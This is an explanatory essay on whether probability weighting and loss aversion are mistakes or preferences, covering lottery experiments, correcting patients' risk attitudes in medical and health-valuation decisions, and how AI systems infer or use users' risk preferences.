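Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people whether they endorsed rules of consistent choice before showing them any conflict between those rules and their own choices. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and described six rules, using coloured circles to stand for lotteries. Participants endorsed a rule by letting it determine a choice for them, for real money. They then made 33 choices between lotteries. Whenever someone's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the experimenters showed them the rule and the choices side by side. The participant could change the choices, drop the rule, or leave both as they were.

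Probability weighting can lead people to violate two of the six rules, branch independence and independence. Branch independence is a version of the sure-thing principle for lotteries with stated probabilities, and Allais's choices violate it. Independence says that a person who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery. The common ratio effect violates this rule, because dividing every chance of winning by four amounts to mixing each option with the same large chance of winning nothing.

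| | Endorsed the rule | Conflicts | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | about 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed both the rule and their choices, or made new choices that still broke the rule.

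Endorsing a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. People who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not endorsed it. When people did resolve a conflict between a rule and their choices, they usually kept the rule, and Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes.

The results for independence are less clear, because people left nearly half of the conflicts alone. The figures for dominance suggest that leaving a conflict alone is not good evidence of a considered preference. People also left alone about half of the choices in which they had picked a plainly worse lottery, and hardly anyone would defend those on reflection. Tiredness may partly explain why people left conflicts alone. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule, they left 33%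 of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

People might also change their choices to please the experimenter. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. On average, only 11% of people endorsed these opposite rules. When their choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. Some people will evidently change their choices to fit a senseless rule, but not often enough to explain the overall results.

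Deference is harder to rule out for independence, though. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people, of whom 75% endorsed independence and 25% endorsed its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. When their choices conflicted with its opposite, the figures were 31% and 22%. The people who sided with independence also don't seem to have been the most reflective. Participants with below-average scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule.

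Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the fast responses may reflect a strong preference for the rule, but the responses could equally come from people who accept whatever a rule prescribes. The experiment gives good evidence that people regret breaking some rules, such as transitivity. When their choices conflicted with that rule, they changed the choices in 66% of cases and dropped the rule in 5%. The result for branch independence also suggests regret, but it is based on 22 conflicts from a single question. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments since 2010 have tried to find out whether people break such rules by mistake or on purpose.

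### Pricing gambles without the risk

A different approach is to remove the risk and see whether the distortion remains. Ryan Oprea's *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024) reports an experiment that did this, with 184 online participants in its main version. Each lottery was described as a set of 100 boxes. In one lottery, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty, and the participant would receive the contents of a box opened at random. Participants priced each lottery and its "deterministic mirror", which had the same boxes but paid the average of all 100. The mirror of this lottery pays $22.50 for certain, so no attitude to risk can justify valuing it at anything else. A mirror of Carol's risk would be a certain bill for $100, which is 10% of $1,000. If she paid $200 to be rid of that bill, she would lose $100.

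People mispriced the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries. They overvalued sets with few full boxes and undervalued sets with many, and did the reverse when the boxes held losses. This four-part pattern, which Tversky and Kahneman found, was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who mispriced mirrors this way also tended to misprice lotteries (correlation 0.62). By Oprea's classification, 82% of people showed the pattern in mirrors, and only 14% showed it in lotteries alone. In another version, with university students and stakes five times as high, the four-part pattern was weaker in both tasks, and loss aversion in mirrors was only 54% as strong as in lotteries.

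Oprea interprets this as evidence that much of what looks like probability weighting consists of mistakes. He suggests that people make a rough estimate to avoid the effort of working out how to value the boxes. Hard arithmetic does not seem to be the cause, because making it easier by using four boxes instead of 100, and sometimes prizes of $20 instead of $25, made little difference.

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber's 2023 paper "Cognitive Uncertainty" helps explain why rough estimates would produce this pattern. The term refers to people's doubt about whether their own choice is the best one for them. People who don't trust their calculations may lean towards a middling answer. Suppose someone works out that a 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50, but moves a fifth of the way towards $12.50, the middle of the range. They will price it at $4.50, and will price a 90% chance at $20.50 instead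 of $22.50. They are acting as if the chances were 18% and 82%, although they know the true chances and have no particular taste for risk.

Oprea reports that Enke and Graeber measured people's doubt, also made problems more complex, and traced much of probability weighting to this kind of insensitivity. They found similar distortions when people formed expectations and updated beliefs, where attitudes to risk should not matter. In Oprea's own experiment, people who thought they had probably chosen badly showed stronger distortions in both lotteries and mirrors.

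### The dispute over the mirrors

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu, 2025) argues that Oprea's participants were confused. Before the experiment, 75% of them got at least one comprehension question wrong. Uri Simonsohn reports on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, that 21% of people in Oprea's data valued 10% of $25 more than 90% of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Among the quarter of participants who made no comprehension errors, the median price of each mirror was at or near its true value, while the median prices of lotteries followed prospect theory.

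Some confused participants may have mistaken mirrors for lotteries. Others may have answered almost at random, which can produce the same pattern. Suppose four-fifths of a group correctly price the mirror of a 10% chance at $2.50, and the rest name random amounts between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the group's mean price is $4.50. The mean would also be $4.50 if everyone named a price a fifth of the way from $2.50 to $12.50. But the median would be $2.50 in the first case and $4.50 in the second.

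In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) argues that the median hides too much. Even among people who made no comprehension errors, the mean prices of mirrors were distorted in the direction of prospect theory in every task. About three-quarters of the errors went that way, and errors in mirrors still predicted behaviour in lotteries. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules and let them retry after a wrong answer. On the questions about how mirrors pay, the error rate fell by more than half from the first to the last, and only 10% of people consistently answered as if a mirror were a lottery. He also says he never claimed that lotteries and mirrors were the same, only that people make similar mistakes in both.

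The direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it seems, because random answers would also mostly err in the direction prospect theory predicts. A price for the mirror of a 10% chance can be at most $2.50 too low, but it can be up to $22.50 too high. People who answer both tasks carelessly will also create a correlation between them. Oprea can accept much of this, since careless answers are mistakes rather than preferences. The critics' best evidence is that the typical participant who made no comprehension errors priced mirrors correctly but still weighted probabilities in lotteries. Neither misunderstanding the payments nor a general inability to work out averages can explain that. The weighting could be a preference, or risk might make the problem harder in some other way. Oprea cites an experiment by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues in which people bidding for an object of uncertain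 value overbid about 20 percentage points less often once the experimenters removed the uncertainty.

Later experiments also disagree. According to Oprea, Ferdinand Vieider found that people made nearly identical choices with mirrors and lotteries when they chose between two options. George Wu, one of Oprea's critics, used 30 such choices in *No smoke with mirrors* and found large differences. With lotteries, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, as prospect theory predicts, but with mirrors they did not. However, only about half of them took the gamble with a 10% chance of winning, so most did not favor long shots. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of people pricing mirrors valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25. People who avoided this mistake gave prices much closer to the true values.

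### Checking what people understood

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) studied the common ratio effect and checked whether people understood every choice. Their main experiment had 999 participants, and their follow-ups had about 3,000 more. In one pair of choices, a person picks between $25 for certain and an 80% chance of $30, and then between a 20% chance of $25 and a 16% chance of $30. The riskless version of the first choice offers $25 or "0.8 × $30", both paid for certain. Participants also filled in a table stating the chance of each result and what it would pay.

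Misunderstanding did not seem to cause the common ratio effect among people who filled in the table before choosing. They chose the safer option more often in the first kind of choice than in the second, by 15 percentage points when they completed the tables correctly and by 8 points when they made errors.

Among people who filled in the tables afterwards, the gap was 17 points with risk and 14 points without it. This similarity is weaker support for Oprea than it appears, because many of these people had mistaken the riskless tasks for risky ones. When Bernheim and colleagues looked only at tasks that people had understood, or stressed in the instructions that there was no risk, the effect shrank sharply in the riskless tasks but remained strong in the risky ones.

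This is the best evidence so far that at least one of the choice patterns behind probability weighting isn't only due to confusion or poor arithmetic. It doesn't show that the pattern is a considered preference, because the researchers didn't ask people to defend their choices. In the riskless tasks, people completed the table correctly for about a quarter of their wrong choices, so they can understand the options and still choose badly. The experiment tested the common ratio effect, whereas Oprea's tested the prices people put on small and large chances, and the two may have different causes.

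Bernheim and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, to test whether doubt is a sign of error. Confident choices showed the common ratio effect, with a gap of 19 points in the usual direction, while choices rated below 50 showed a gap of 15 points in the opposite direction. If the effect came from choices that people knew they had made badly, it should have been weaker when they felt confident.

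In a follow-up, 600 people explained why they had felt unsure. Often they worried that their chosen gamble might not pay off, or they thought the two options were almost equally good. Neither is a reason to think they had chosen badly. In the risky tasks, less confident people also responded more strongly to changes in the chances and prizes, the opposite of what we would expect if doubt pulled them towards a middling answer. Enke and Graeber's account may still be right about prices, where people can lean towards a middling answer. But an adviser who hears that a client is unsure about a gamble should ask why before treating the choice as a mistake.

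### Experience and explanation

If weighting comes from noisy calculation, giving people the result of the calculation should reduce it. Oprea cites three studies from 1969 to 2020 as evidence that telling people a lottery's average payoff has little effect on how they value it. We would expect this if people had considered preferences and already knew that the average was not what they cared about. Oprea argues instead that knowing the average is enough to value a mirror but not a lottery, because people still have to work out how much risk they are willing to accept. On his view, a person can have a genuine attitude to risk and still fail to express it in a price.

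Practice seems to have more effect than information. Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker found in 2006 that people's choices in Allais's problems moved towards expected utility when they could think about repeated choices and see the results. The change was smaller when they could think but not see the results. In 2009 van de Kuilen found that probability weighting also weakened with repeated choices and feedback.

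These results count against the idea that probability weighting is a fixed taste, but they don't show that the first choices were mistakes. People who watch many gambles play out may start to judge each one by its average outcome, as the cautious Rhoda nearly does with a package of 100 bets but not with a single bet. Thinking alone also had less effect than feedback, which suggests that the change was not simply the result of reflection.

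Experience can mislead people too. In a 2004 experiment by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, people learned about lotteries by sampling them instead of reading the probabilities, and behaved as if they gave rare events too little weight. One reason is that small samples often contain no rare events. Someone who draws ten times from a lottery with a 10% chance of a loss has a 35% chance of never seeing the loss.

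Carol would face the same problem if she learned only from her own life. If her risk is 10% a year, she has a 59% chance of going five years without a loss. She might then drop her policy. That would be the right choice given her utilities and the true probability, but five lucky years would be a poor reason for it.

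## How does correcting a client's risk preferences work?

An adviser who thinks Carol is wrong to insure against a 10% chance of loss as if it were 20% can try to talk her out of it. But some clients can't be consulted. For example, a doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose only recorded wishes are answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. For such cases, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed using prospect theory to work out the patient's utilities from the answers, and then choosing the treatment with the highest expected utility.

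The doctor first estimates how strongly the patient weights probabilities and dislikes losses. The doctor then finds the utilities that would lead someone with those tendencies to give the patient's recorded answers. To compare treatments, the doctor combines these utilities with the unweighted medical probabilities and gives losses no extra penalty.

### A decision about surgery

Suppose a patient says that living with a chronic condition is exactly as good as a treatment with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. Health economists call this comparison a standard gamble. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the usual calculation gives the condition a utility of 0.90.

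That calculation assumes the patient maximises expected utility. If the patient instead has the 1992 weights for gains, a 90% chance gets a weight of 0.71. Without loss aversion, the treatment is worth 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0 = 0.71 to the patient, so the condition must have a utility of 0.71 too.

Now a surgeon offers an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death.

| | Utility of the condition | Value of the operation | Advice |
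|---|---|---|---|
| Answer taken at face value | 0.90 | 0.80 | Decline |
| Correcting | 0.71 | 0.80 | Operate |
| Following | 0.71 | 0.61 | Decline |

An adviser who follows the patient's risk preferences and one who corrects them agree that the condition has a utility of 0.71, but disagree about how much weight an 80% chance of full health should get. The patient gives it a weight of 0.61.

The corrected method recommends any operation with a success rate above 71%, although the patient said that nothing below 90% would be worth the risk. A doctor who applies the correction in this case exposes the patient to a 20% risk of death when the patient's stated limit was 10%.

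Taking the answer at face value gives the same advice as following the patient's own weights only because the operation has the same form as the survey question. The advice can differ if the patient can't stay as they are and the alternative to surgery is a drug with a 90% chance of leaving them with the chronic condition and a 10% chance of death. At face value, the drug scores 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, which is higher than the operation's score. With correction, it scores 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64, which is lower than the operation's. By the patient's own weights, the drug scores 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.51 and the operation scores 0.61. The face-value method uses a utility for the condition that is inflated by probability weighting, then ignores weighting when comparing the treatments. Even an adviser who rejects correction therefore has a reason to find out how the patient weights probabilities.

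### Reconciling conflicting answers

Bleichrodt and colleagues were responding to the known problem that two methods of measuring utilities give systematically different results, though under expected utility they should agree. The probability equivalence method, such as the standard gamble, fixes the certain outcome and varies the chances in a gamble until the person is indifferent between the two. The certainty equivalence method fixes the chances and varies the certain outcome.

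Loss aversion can explain why. When the certain outcome stays fixed, people tend to treat it as their reference point, so they see full health as a gain and death as a loss. If λ is the person's loss aversion and p is the chance of the better outcome that makes them indifferent, the corrected utility of the certain outcome is

U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ · w⁻(1 − p)].

Suppose a patient finds eight more years of life for certain as good as an even chance of 20 years or immediate death. Asked later what chance of 20 years would be as good as eight for certain, the patient says 70%. Taken at face value, the first answer gives eight years a utility of 0.50 and the second gives 0.70. If the patient saw every outcome as a gain in the first question, the 1992 weights correct 0.50 to 0.42. In the second question, with a loss aversion of 2.25, the formula gives 0.53 / (0.53 + 2.25 × 0.33), which is also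 0.42, so a single set of utilities explains both answers.

In Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment, their correction removed the discrepancies between the two methods. They recommended corrected utilities only when the adviser can't address the biases directly in an interactive session. For the surgery patient, adding loss aversion would lower the utility of the condition from 0.71 to 0.65, slightly strengthening the corrected case for operating.

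### Valuing health

Health agencies often compare treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a worse state is weighted by that state's lower utility. These utilities can come from the standard gamble or from the time trade-off, in which people say how many healthy years would be as good as a longer time in poor health. If six healthy years are as good as ten years with severe pain, severe pain has a utility of 0.6. The time trade-off involves no risk, so probability weighting can't affect it, but loss aversion can, because people are asked to give up years of life. The usual calculation also assumes that each year of life is worth the same.

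Standard gambles typically produce higher utilities than time trade-offs. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) tested whether correction would close the gap. They asked 97 students to imagine falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and measured the utility of three health states by both methods. They used separate questions about length of life to measure each student's probability weighting, loss aversion and utility for extra years.

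| Average utility | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Standard gamble, corrected | Time trade-off, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with walking and usual activities | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Moderate problems with walking, slight problems with usual activities, slight pain | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Moderate problems with walking and usual activities, slight problems with self-care, severe pain | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

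After correction, the differences between the two methods were no longer statistically significant. This is fairly good evidence for the correction, because the students' weights and loss aversion came from separate questions and the researchers did not choose them to make the methods agree.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. A companion article, *The Corrective Approach* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019), warns that correction may simply squeeze all the values together, which would make any two methods agree. The averages suggest that this explains only part of the agreement. Correction reduced the distance between the mildest and the most severe state by about a fifth, but the gaps between the methods by 70% to 86%.

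The low values are harder to accept. If each year of life is worth the same, a utility of 0.49 means a person would give up about half their remaining life to get rid of slight problems with walking and usual activities. The official Dutch value for that state is 0.88. Some of the difference comes from the sample of young, healthy students, whose uncorrected answers were already low, but correction made the difference much larger.

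The choice of method could change which treatments a health service pays for. Lipman and colleagues consider a treatment that costs €20,000 a year and restores people in the second state to full health. Using standard gambles, its cost per QALY is about €68,000 before correction and €37,000 after. Correction also raises the value of cures relative to prevention. Before correction, curing someone in the mildest state is worth 0.25 QALYs a year, and preventing a decline from the mildest to the most severe state is worth 0.23. After correction, the cure is worth 0.49 and prevention 0.19, because correction lowers the value of every imperfect state while full health stays at 1.

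As of 2019, no country had adopted corrected values in its guidelines, and only one study, in Spain, had estimated a full national set. Researchers were still testing the method's validity several years later. One such test, *The corrective approach for health utility measurement using time trade-off* (2023), describes the published results as consistent with theory.

### Average weights and individual patients

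The surgery example used weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from choices about money. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, observe that much of the literature also assumes values from earlier studies or estimates only some of prospect theory's parameters. In a medical decision, borrowing values this way can reverse the advice.

For the students in the health experiment, the median γ for gains was 0.92, compared with 0.61 in the 1992 study. With a γ of 0.92, a 90% chance gets a weight of 0.88, so the corrected utility of the chronic condition is also 0.88 and the patient should decline the operation. The advice changes from surgery to no surgery when γ rises to about 0.73. If we also include the students' median loss aversion of 2 and their median weighting for losses, the utility falls to 0.77 and the advice changes back to surgery. These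 calculations all use published estimates and the same answer from the patient.

Individuals also differ in the direction of their weighting. For gains, 42% of the students had a γ above 1, so they tended to underweight small chances and overweight large ones. A patient with a γ of 1.2 would give a 90% chance a weight of 0.92, so the condition would have a utility of 0.92. Correcting with the 1992 weights would move the estimate in the wrong direction, and the doctor would recommend an operation that the patient should refuse even by the standard of expected utility. The loss, 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12, is as bad as swapping a 12% chance of full health for a 12% chance of death.

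Measuring each patient separately would avoid this, but it takes time, and the answers contain errors. The students' sessions lasted about 55 minutes, and 29 of the 97 rated a health state below one that was worse in at least one respect and better in none. The result also depends on the formula. The gap between the two methods remained when Lipman and colleagues fitted standard curves, including the 1992 weighting formula, to each student's answers. It closed only when they used the measured weights without assuming a particular curve.

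These errors matter less if the adviser wants to follow the surgery patient's own preferences. Someone who requires a 90% chance of success will refuse an operation with an 80% chance, whatever their probability weights are. The adviser needs to know the weights only when the available treatments differ in form from the question the patient answered, as the drug did.

### Is there a rational chooser underneath?

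Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject the idea that correcting preferences reveals what a person really wants, and better measurement would not answer their objection. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they use the term "preference purification" for attempts to reconstruct what someone would have chosen without errors of reasoning. On their reading, such attempts treat each person as a perfectly rational agent inside an outer layer of psychology that distorts the agent's wishes. They argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe in this agent.

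One of their examples is Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front of the counter. If Joe had unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control, he would know exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would help his health. But these facts may not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is nearer the front, and he has no hidden preference for a planner to discover.

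They then ask where the error lies in Allais's choices. It would be easy to find if people tried to calculate expected utility but used the wrong probabilities. But people who face Allais's gambles are told the probabilities and would repeat them correctly if asked. The surgery patient likewise knows that the risk of death in the survey question is 10%. Expected utility roughly predicts many of people's choices, but that doesn't show that people make them by attempting an expected utility calculation and getting it wrong.

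Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Like the tariffs, Oprea's riskless boxes have a correct price, and people's errors in pricing them suggest some probability weighting may be a mistake too. The operation has no such price. Even if the patient misjudged the value of a 90% chance, we couldn't assume careful thought would lead them to maximize expected utility. They might instead adopt a cautious rule like Rhoda's.

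Bleichrodt and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They admit, in a passage that Infante and colleagues quote, that "the very existence of true underlying preferences" is controversial, and defend their assumptions as the best available when someone has to decide using poor data. Infante and colleagues don't object to this more modest version, which they call regularisation. An economist who maps unemployment may have to assign one home address to a person who has two. Similarly, a doctor who believes in expected utility may adjust a patient's answers to fit it, but can't then tell the family that the adjusted answers show what the patient would have chosen by thinking more clearly.

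*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a more ambitious defence by distinguishing procedural rationality (how a person reasons) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). If purified preferences are understood in terms of structural rationality, we don't need to imagine an inner agent who reasons perfectly. This answers the psychological objection, but an adviser still has to decide which attitudes to change when they conflict. Savage could have made his choices consistent by keeping his preference for gamble C and giving up the one for the certain million. Someone who accepts Buchak's theory would see no conflict between these two preferences.

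*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result for the project. It distinguishes approaches that require a person's true preferences to stay the same across contexts from approaches based on consumer sovereignty, its term for deferring to the person. Correcting the surgery patient's risk preferences puts consistency with expected utility ahead of deference to the patient.

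Lipman and colleagues claim only that weighting biases measurements of a health state's utility, not that it is irrational. The standard gamble is supposed to measure how bad a condition is, so an answer that also reflects the patient's attitude to risk measures the wrong thing. They add that loss aversion may reflect the real emotional impact of losses, and that people may weight an outcome heavily because they think it deserves more attention. Policy makers could account for such attitudes later, for example by adding a premium for treatments that prevent losses of health. This defence justifies using 0.71 for the chronic condition, but it doesn't justify counting the 80% chance of success as 0.80 when the patient would count it as 0.61.

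### Judging welfare by the client's own weights

The economist Glenn Harrison and the philosopher and economist Don Ross keep the client's risk attitude in the final calculation. Harrison had already applied the idea to insurance with Jia Min Ng in *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance* (2016). They compare the premium with the guaranteed amount of money the cover is worth to the buyer, given the buyer's beliefs and risk preferences. The method also works for people who are "optimistic" or "pessimistic" about losses, as in rank-dependent utility.

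Suppose an insurer offers Carol a policy for $150. She gives the 10% chance of losing $1,000 a weight of 20%, so the cover is worth $200 to her and the policy makes her $50 better off. An adviser who corrects the weight to 10% values the cover at $100 and concludes that the policy makes her $50 worse off.

*Willingness to Pay for Insurance in Denmark* combines an insurer's claims records with measurements of risk attitudes from a representative sample of Danish adults. Households would pay only marginally more than the actuarially fair price for car, home and house insurance under expected utility, but significantly more under rank-dependent utility. Insurers have to charge more than the fair price to cover their costs, so the choice of theory may determine whether a typical policy counts as good for the customer.

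An adviser who judges welfare by a client's own weights can still conclude that a purchase would be a mistake. If Carol paid $250 for the policy, she would lose $50 by her own standard, and the adviser should tell her so. Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, argue that economists must give up the naive view that choices always reveal preferences, and must include an account of mistaken choices in their models. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to whoever produces it. On this approach, Carol's risk attitude is the one that makes the best sense of her choices as a whole, and the economist doesn't need to find it stored in her mind.

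The weakness of the approach is that it can treat a systematic mistake as a preference. If Carol consistently overvalues insurance because she makes a rough estimate and adjusts it too little, a model fitted to her choices will record that habit as her risk attitude and count the $150 policy as a benefit, even if she would regret buying it after working through the numbers. Statistical models can separate her usual pattern from random slips, but they can't show whether she would defend that pattern.

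In *Varieties of paternalism and the heterogeneity of utility structures* (2017), Harrison and Ross describe a consulting project for an investment bank in which they could not apply the popular distinction between "nudging" people towards better choices and "boosting" their ability to choose for themselves. They offer no general rule for when to intervene, and conclude that economists who give this kind of advice have to make an ethical judgment in each case about how much paternalism is appropriate.

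## What do AI systems learn about a user's risk preferences?

An AI assistant that compares insurance policies and books restaurants for someone sees many of their choices, and could try to infer from them what the person values and how they treat risk. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this problem. It represents what a person wants with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation and plays much the same role as utility. To infer rewards from actions, a program has to assume something about how people choose, including the mistakes they make.

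### Separating wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that we cannot infer that assumption from behaviour alone. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's wants into actions, and show that any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. Suppose an assistant knows that Carol buys insurance against a 10% chance of losing $1,000 whenever it costs less than $200, and refuses it whenever it costs more.

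| What Carol wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| More money | She counts the 10% chance as 20% and takes the better option |
| Nothing in particular | She buys below $200 and refuses above it, whatever she wants |
| To buy below $200 and refuse above it | She does exactly what she wants |
| To refuse below $200 and buy above it | She always does what she wants least |
| Less money | She counts the 10% chance as 20% and takes the worse option |

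Every row predicts the same purchases, but an assistant that believed the last row would try to lose Carol's money. This ambiguity is broader than the one in the rescaling argument, which left the ranking of outcomes within each state unchanged. Watching Carol in more situations doesn't necessarily help, because we can extend each row to predict her choices in those situations too.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't tell us which row is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. We can work out Carol's choices from any complete explanation of them, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of those choices. The three middle rows add little to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The last row is about as simple as the first, because it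 only reverses what she wants and how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that a sensible explanation of a real person must be more complicated than the middle rows, because it has to specify that person's biases in detail.

They conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions", which it cannot learn from observation. One might be that people usually prefer more money to less, which is safe enough and rules out the last row. But we still couldn't tell whether Carol weights the probability, dreads the loss or overestimates the risk. The assistant could ask her, but it would then have to assume that she understood the question and answered sincerely.

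### When the model of the person is wrong

Most algorithms assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose actions with a higher expected reward. If R(a) is the expected reward of action a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = exp(θ · R(a)) / [exp(θ · R(a₁)) + … + exp(θ · R(aₙ))],

where a₁ to aₙ are the available actions. With θ = 0 the person chooses at random, and with a large θ they almost always take the best action.

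Under the noisy-rationality model, a person never chooses a worse option more often than a better one. Carol regularly pays $150 for cover against an average loss of $100, so a program that assumed this model and linear utility for small sums would have to conclude that losing $1,000 is especially bad for her. To explain why she would pay up to $200, it would treat the loss as twice as bad as it really is, and so mistake her for Bob, who dreads missing the rent.

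Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which reward functions remain possible under the standard models of choice, and how far real behaviour can depart from each model before the inference fails. They think nobody will fully remove ambiguity or error from such models, except perhaps in very narrow domains. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm to the inference than irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A program that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to them as the larger one.

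Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, represent a person's risk attitude as a utility function and learn it from demonstrations. They show that behaviour in one environment doesn't fully determine the function, and that observing the person in several environments reduces the ambiguity. But a method that puts the whole risk attitude into utility would record Carol's probability weighting as a curve in her utility for money. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), which studies people who discount the future unevenly, lists prospect theory as a subject for future work.

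### Systems that use prospect theory

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of cumulative prospect theory to help robots predict what people will do. In one study, 30 people imagined driving a late rental car towards a yellow light. They would get a $500 ticket if they ran a red light, or pay a fine for returning the car late if they stopped. Most chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was the better option on average. A noisily rational model cannot predict that, because the closest it can get is an even split. In a second study, people stacked cups with a robot arm. When the robot predicted cautious choices, it got in their way less and they finished more efficiently.

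Kwon and colleagues pooled the drivers' answers, so their model describes the group rather than any one driver. The model also didn't have to explain why people stopped, because a self-driving car waiting to turn only has to predict whether the other driver will stop. An adviser has to know whether the driver overestimates the risk or strongly wants to avoid the ticket.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses prospect theory to train language models. The method learns from examples that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. Its training formula includes a reference point and an S-shaped value curve. One setting controls risk aversion, and separate weights for desirable and undesirable answers replace the loss-aversion setting. In models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, the method matched or beat a leading method that learns from pairs of answers.

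Despite its origins, KTO does not learn how an individual weights probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues left probability weighting out because people who read a model's answer don't see the probabilities of the other answers it could have given. The developer chooses the settings for risk and loss aversion before training. The "losses" are also bad answers from the model, so even perfectly chosen settings would not show how Carol feels about losing $1,000.

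### Advice that follows one answer

Language models that give investment advice usually learn a client's risk attitude by being told it. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested how much this information affects the advice. They gave 1,000 invented client profiles to GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4, and asked each model to build a portfolio from 20 products. Age, income, savings and other features varied almost independently across the profiles, so the researchers could fit a simpler statistical model to the recommendations and see which features predicted them.

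Stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight in most of the models. Age and investment horizon mattered much less, and income had little influence. GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly. Web search made GPT-4o's cash recommendations depend less on a single feature, but made its share recommendations depend slightly more on one. It also made the three GPT-5.4 models give different clients more similar portfolios.

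Ross and Lo argue that no sound rule for advising clients would depend so heavily on one feature. A model that follows a client's stated risk tolerance may not be respecting the client's values, because clients can report the same low tolerance for different reasons. A model given only that report cannot tell these clients apart. One may refuse to take risks because she gives small chances of loss extra weight. Another may work in an industry that lays people off when share prices fall, so she would need money most when her shares were worth least. A third may overestimate the chance of a crash. A forecast could change the third client's mind, and the second might be happy to own assets that hold their value in a downturn.

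### Asking the same person twice

A person's own answer about how much risk they will take is also unreliable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used an American survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. The question had four possible answers, and 41% of people chose a different one the second time. The researchers built profiles of 800 of these households, kept every fact except the risk answer at its 2007 value, and asked seven models what share of the household's financial assets should be in stocks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Mistral Large 4, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

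Switching from the 2007 answer to the 2009 answer moved the recommended share by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points in households whose answer had changed. When the answer was the same both times, the share moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The average change was 20 points for people under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 or over.

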